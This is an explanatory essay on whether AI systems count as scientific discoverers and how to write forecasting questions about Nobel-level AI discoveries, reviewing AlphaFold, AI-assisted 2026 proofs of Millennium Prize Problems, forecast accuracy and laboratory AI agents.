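The case for calling AlphaFold a discoverer is that it produced the new knowledge. Hassabis and Jumper could not have worked out the shape of even one difficult protein by hand, while AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Manyika (2026), a Google executive, reports in *Introductory Notes*, his introduction to a journal issue on AI and science, that more than 3.3 million scientists have used these predictions. He also cites a group of scientists who consider AI a "foundational mechanism for discovery" and no longer a peripheral tool. Some people go further in casual speech. A researcher who was in DeepMind's London office when the prize was announced wrote, in *Watching AlphaFold win the Nobel Prize*, that AlphaFold itself had won.

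The argument for calling AlphaFold an instrument is that Nobel committees have long honoured people who invent research tools and methods. Ernst Ruska shared the 1986 physics prize for the electron microscope, and Frederick Sanger and Walter Gilbert shared half of the 1980 chemistry prize for methods of reading DNA. Sequencing machines have since read far more DNA than any person could, but people still credit the inventors of the methods rather than the machines.

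Baker's half of the 2024 prize offers a closer comparison. In 2003 his group used the program Rosetta to design Top7, a protein with a shape and sequence unlike any known in nature. Rosetta searched possible sequences and structures and ranked the candidates, so in a sense the computer found Top7, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits Baker and his coworkers.

AlphaFold did more of the intellectual work than most instruments do. Unlike a microscope, which shows an object in front of it, AlphaFold infers the shape of a protein nobody has measured, using regularities that no person taught it.

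Even so, AlphaFold is better described as an instrument than as a discoverer. The prize-winning achievement was a general and reliable way to predict protein shapes, and people devised it. Predicting the shape of one more bacterial protein would not win a Nobel. If an AI system had noticed that the folding problem could now be solved and had designed AlphaFold itself, the case for calling that system a discoverer would be very strong.

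### How each wording turns out

Forecasting questions about AlphaFold's creators avoided these difficulties. Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*, which covered the years before 2030, resolved yes, with a community prediction of 99 percent from 45 forecasters. A Manifold market with the same title stood at 43 percent in a copy stored the month before the announcement. Its rules required the official Nobel website to list the creators as winners "specifically for their contributions" to AlphaFold. When one trader asked whether a creator's prize for something else, such as literature, would count, another quoted the rule.

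The market on a major scientific discovery by 2030 has no such rule. Before the prize, one trader argued that the market would clearly resolve yes if AlphaFold won a Nobel. Copies of the Manifold page saved in September and October 2025, almost a year after AlphaFold's creators won, still show the market open at 86 percent, with no clarification. The copies may contain older data, because the comments date from before the prize. It is unclear whether the market's creator has resolved it since.

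The Nobel Turing Challenge is much stricter because the AI must oversee the whole project, according to Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025).

| Wording | Did the 2024 chemistry prize satisfy it? | Deciding word | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: creators of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize before 2030 | Yes | "creators" | Hassabis and Jumper led the team that built it |
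| Manifold: "AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030", meaning "Nobel Prize worth work" | Unclear | "AI" | The work was worth a prize, but the title does not say whether the AI must make the discovery or only help |
| Metaculus: "When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?" | No | "win" | All three winners were people |
| Marcus–Brundage bet: Nobel-caliber discoveries with "little or no human involvement" | No | "involvement" | People chose the problem and designed the method |
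| Nobel Turing Challenge: an AI makes major discoveries autonomously | No | "autonomously" | AlphaFold carried out one step of a project that people ran |

Marcus and Brundage made their bet two months after the announcement, so they evidently wanted something that AlphaFold had not already done.

### Writing a question that doesn't split its readers

The latest chemistry prize did not revive the dispute, since it went to two chemists, Henri Kagan and Kenso Soai, for work that was not on AI (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026*, 2026). But another prize for work done with AI will probably come eventually, and forecasters can prepare for it by writing better questions.

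Manifold's *Major physics discovery thanks to AI by the end of 2025?* shows how hard it is to define AI's contribution to a discovery. Its creator at first required a breakthrough that would conceivably never have happened without AI. After a trader objected that people might eventually manage almost anything without it, the creator added the words "on this timescale". Another trader pointed out that if fitting a curve to data counts as AI, AI will probably play a part in any big discovery. The creator was willing to count software that only picked out strange objects in a telescope's data, if those objects led to the overthrow of an established theory. The creator also confirmed that the final decision would be subjective.

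AI discoveries are easier to judge in mathematics. Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* uses a fixed list of open problems from August 2025. A proof counts only if most mathematicians accept it, and the market stays open long enough for disputes to emerge. The natural sciences have no comparable list, and many of their best discoveries answer questions that nobody had asked before.

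A forecasting question about Nobel-worthy discoveries needs judges. In *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (2025), Besiroglu describes a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt about whether, by March 2030, AI will be able to match papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI must work autonomously, without detailed mathematical guidance, and may use $100,000 of computing per paper. These terms are clear, but Litt, one of the two bettors, decides the result.

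A question about a Nobel-worthy discovery could borrow the best of these rules:

> Will an AI system make a discovery in physics, chemistry or medicine by 31 December 2032 that ranks with work that has won a Nobel Prize?

- The published paper or the research records must name the AI system and show that it proposed the central idea and drew the main conclusion. A Nobel Prize is not required, and a prize for the people who built or ran the system is not enough.
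- People may choose the general problem, supply data and equipment, and carry out experiments that the system has designed. They may not propose the central idea, design the decisive experiment or pick the important result out of the system's output. If the discovery is a method, an AI system must have devised it.
- The question's author names five scientists as judges before forecasting opens. At least three must be science laureates or former members of a Nobel science committee. None may have worked on the discovery or have a financial interest in an AI company. Four of the five must vote yes.
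- The discovery must be public by the end of 2032, and the judges must vote by the end of 2035, which gives other laboratories time to repeat the work. If no discovery has four votes by then, the answer is no.

An achievement like AlphaFold would not count under these rules, because people devised the method. A new plastic that an AI made by chance would not count either if a chemist had to notice that it mattered.

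The rules would still miss some real discoveries. If a laboratory published an AI's finding under its researchers' names and kept the records private, the judges might never learn what the system had done. Three years may also be too short to recognise an important result. Judges who met in 2008 to assess Karikó and Weissman's 2005 paper on mRNA could easily have voted no.

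## Have the AI discoveries of 2025 and 2026 reached that rank?

In 2026, AI systems produced, or helped to produce, several mathematical proofs that rank with work that has won the Fields Medal. The most famous is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems have also had promising laboratory results in physics, chemistry and medicine, but none yet compares with prize-winning work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

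In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

The sum only works for some values of s, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at the negative even numbers. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. These zeros determine how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. If he was right, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the conjecture one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

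On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

A Lean proof could mislead people if the code proved a subtly different statement, or if the checking program accepted a faulty step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both within a day. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They then ran the proof through several separately written checkers, two of which come with formal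 proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks on his university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations used to prove them.

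The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, but nobody could explain the whole proof when it came out. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge and Claude drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. Rubinstein's guide, which was 265 pages by November 22, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but does not prove any of them outright.

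On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a Lean version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed the same kinds of check. A mathematician could conceivably read that much code, but it would still not be an explanation.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge's proof builds on a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. In its simplest form, the method is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If each of N solutions is a zero repeated m times, then N is at most d/m, so more repeats give a tighter limit. The method is hard to apply to whole numbers because repeated zeros have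 no obvious counterpart there.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note by Alpöge. He writes that he had the pair combining two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem and guided them to the corresponding situation for the primes. There they tried to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X links for a sum that runs up to X. Alpöge says that this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", that Claude made tens of comparable ones, and that near the end it "far outpaced" him.

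Alpöge's timeline of the work begins on October 6 with a result on Stepanov's method announced by OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so he wasn't starting from human mathematics alone. He also works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and so has an interest in how people see it. He announced the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut, though he rejects the cynical reading of that timing. His is only one participant's account, but it is more believable because it is detailed and he is frank about what he doesn't understand.

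The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearly a prize-worthy result. Pierre Deligne won a Fields Medal in 1978 largely for proving an analogue of the hypothesis in finite number systems, and the original is more famous and was open for longer. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) calls the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics.

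The proof falls short on autonomy because Alpöge chose the problem and found the starting point. He and Claude collaborated, with Claude doing much of the hardest work. Mathematicians disagree on who deserves credit. The Lean and Mathlib communities call it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate only him, whereas Rubinstein calls it the Alpöge–Claude proof.

### Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills

OpenAI had solved another Millennium Prize Problem ten weeks earlier, with much less human guidance. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force drives the fluid. The Clay Institute allows four versions of the problem, and the proof settles the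 two that amount to a disproof.

According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on September 1 on all six Millennium problems that were then open. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. OpenAI started with about 100 copies of the model, called agents, and increased to as many as 10,000 at once. They worked for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages, and the computing cost millions of dollars. Checking the Navier-Stokes proof in Lean took another 17 hours.

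Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This result very probably ranks with Fields Medal work, since Grigori Perelman was offered the medal for proving the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026. It is also the best example so far of an AI working alone. OpenAI says that people supplied the list of problems and the computers, and the agents found the proof.

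The credit is much less clear, because Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on closely related problems for about a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) gives the dates. The pair obtained important results on simpler fluid equations on August 15 and had a proof verified in Lean on August 22. OpenAI began its own effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and reached its result on September 5.

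Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on the Codex sessions that contained the pair's drafts, and says he got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It recognises that they were first on one of the simpler equations.

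If such data did help, some of the human contribution to the proof would lie in the model's training and would not appear in any record of the 88 hours. The dispute also alarmed other mathematicians. The Pioneer reports that 25 Fields Medal winners signed a warning on September 11 that rivalry between AI companies could harm their field. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge and Buckmaster later announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result of their own, on the same day as the Riemann proof.

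OpenAI's next Millennium result solved only part of a problem. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force, and the Clay problem is to prove that the quantum version exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", a minimum energy for its particles. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof of existence. The mass gap was still open in late November. In Douglas, Gross and colleagues' *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. Solving half of a Millennium problem could plausibly earn a Fields Medal, though the case would depend on how much of the argument was already in that earlier work.

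### Why the awards have to wait

The next Fields Medals are due in 2030, and only a person can receive one. Alpöge could be a candidate if he meets the age limit. The committee would have to decide how much of the proof was his.

The Clay Institute awards its prize only after a proof has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world have accepted the result, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as an active problem four days after the announcement. If a journal published a readable proof in mid-2027, the institute could award the prize in mid-2029 at the earliest. OpenAI has said it won't claim the money for Navier–Stokes.

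### How the forecasts did

Nearly every forecast put the date too late. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, and their median date for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis was 2059.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys specialists through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts between August 18 and September 15, 2025, on whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or "substantially assist" in solving one. The median forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, and the middle half of the answers for 2040 ran from 30 to 81 percent. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than a year after the survey closed.

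Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* counts a solution regardless of who finds it. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

| Forecast | Made | Figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI solves the next Millennium problem | November 2025 | 38% | Happened in September 2026 |
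| Metaculus: date of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | Median 2059 | November 2026 |
| LEAP experts: AI solves or substantially assists with a Millennium problem | August to September 2025 | 10% by 2027; 20% by 2030; 60% by 2040 | Happened in September 2026 |
| Metaculus: anyone solves another Millennium problem before 2028 | By January 2025 | 58% | Happened in September 2026 |
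| Metaculus: AI solves one independently, with peer-reviewed publication | June 2026 | Median December 2035 | Solved, but needs a journal |

The Brier score measures a forecast's accuracy as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Zero is perfect, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Metaculus's 38 percent scores 0.38, and the experts' 10 percent by 2027 scores 0.81. The 58 percent forecast does best, at 0.18. However, events with a 10 percent chance sometimes happen, and these questions overlap so much that they amount to one large miss rather than several.

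Forecasters also expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to take longer than it did. According to Mowshowitz, Metaculus users had moved their predicted date to the 2040s by July 2026 and to about 2035 just before the proof, though he notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10 percent chance that any additional Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a 40-day window, putting the chance at 0.05 percent and calling anything above 0.5 percent "badly miscalibrated".

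Traders then became much more optimistic about P versus NP, a Millennium problem about whether every puzzle with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. In a real-money market, the implied probability of a solution before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. Mowshowitz thinks that 5 percent was too low and that the jump was an overreaction.

### Solved problems and open questions

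The independent-AI question on Metaculus could stay open for years. Its median forecast moved from December 2033 in January 2025, when the question had 14 forecasts, to December 2035 in June 2026, when it had 17.

The words "operating independently" probably exclude the Riemann proof, because Alpöge guided the work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets that condition much better, but it would count only once a peer-reviewed journal publishes it. OpenAI may not need a journal article, and journals may prefer the stronger version by Alpöge and Buckmaster, who worked alongside their AI systems. A forecaster who correctly expected an AI to solve a Millennium problem in 2026 could therefore lose points on this question for predicting too early a date.

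LEAP's wording avoids most of this. According to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a panel of five mathematicians judges whether an AI substantially assisted. Claude's part in the Riemann proof would presumably count as substantial assistance, whatever share of the credit belongs to Alpöge. But the panel's answer would reveal little about autonomy, since a helpful assistant and an independent discoverer would both qualify.

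### Laboratory results

Mathematical proofs don't count as Nobel-worthy discoveries, though OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof comes close. Gerard 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman won the 1999 physics prize for mathematical work on a related theory, but their methods let physicists calculate quantities they could then measure. OpenAI's proof gives a rigorous mathematical basis to a theory that physicists already use, but doesn't by itself give them anything new to measure.

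In medicine, the best-documented attempt at the whole cycle of research is Robin, a group of AI agents built by the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (*Robin*, 2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina to clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, people tested them on cells in the laboratory, and Robin analysed the measurements and suggested more. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Robin also proposed a gene-activity experiment to find out how the drug works, and the results pointed to a protein that pumps fats out of cells.

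According to the paper, Robin produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses. People built the system, specified the disease, did the laboratory work and wrote the paper. Robin had more autonomy than AlphaFold, but its finding is far less important. The evidence comes only from cells in a dish, and a drug that helps those cells may do nothing for patients.

OpenAI's protein designs are a more limited test. In November 2026 the company reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised software. The aim was to make proteins that attach to chosen targets, as many drugs do. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and about 11 percent of the designs bound. Specialised models helped supply the sequences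 and choose the candidates.

A success rate of one in nine is useful, because a laboratory can test many designs and keep the ones that work. But David Baker has already won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins by computer. A general model that learns to do the same is a notable advance in AI, but it advances chemistry only modestly unless one of its proteins turns out to do something important.

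### Why the Nobel fields are slower

Volunteers could check the Riemann proof in a day because a proof contains all its own evidence. No software like Lean can verify that ripasudil works. Other laboratories would have to repeat the cell experiments, and doctors would have to give the drug to patients and follow them for a year or more, since the disease usually develops slowly. Ten thousand agents can work on a proof at once, but adding agents wouldn't shorten the time needed to see whether a patient's retina deteriorates. Ripasudil already has a safety record as an eye drop, while a completely new protein would also need years of safety testing.

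Mathematicians had also decided long ago that the Riemann hypothesis mattered. OpenAI took its problems from the Clay Institute's list, so its agents never had to show that they could recognise which results are worthwhile, an ability Stefan Hell considers essential to a discoverer. Biology has no such list, and a system like Robin may produce hundreds of plausible findings that vary widely in value.

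Work from August 2026 provides some evidence against Hell's view. Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it but found a different new result while trying, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined how the result related to earlier work. Claude had evidently picked out something worth publishing that nobody had asked for, although deciding that a theorem deserves a paper is much easier than seeing that an odd laboratory result will change a field.

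The two 2026 medicine laureates who called AI a tool that researchers shouldn't rely on entirely spoke after all these results. Their description still fits the laboratory work, where people chose the disease and ran the tests. It is harder to apply to Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI's researchers gave the AI six problems without expecting it to solve any of them.
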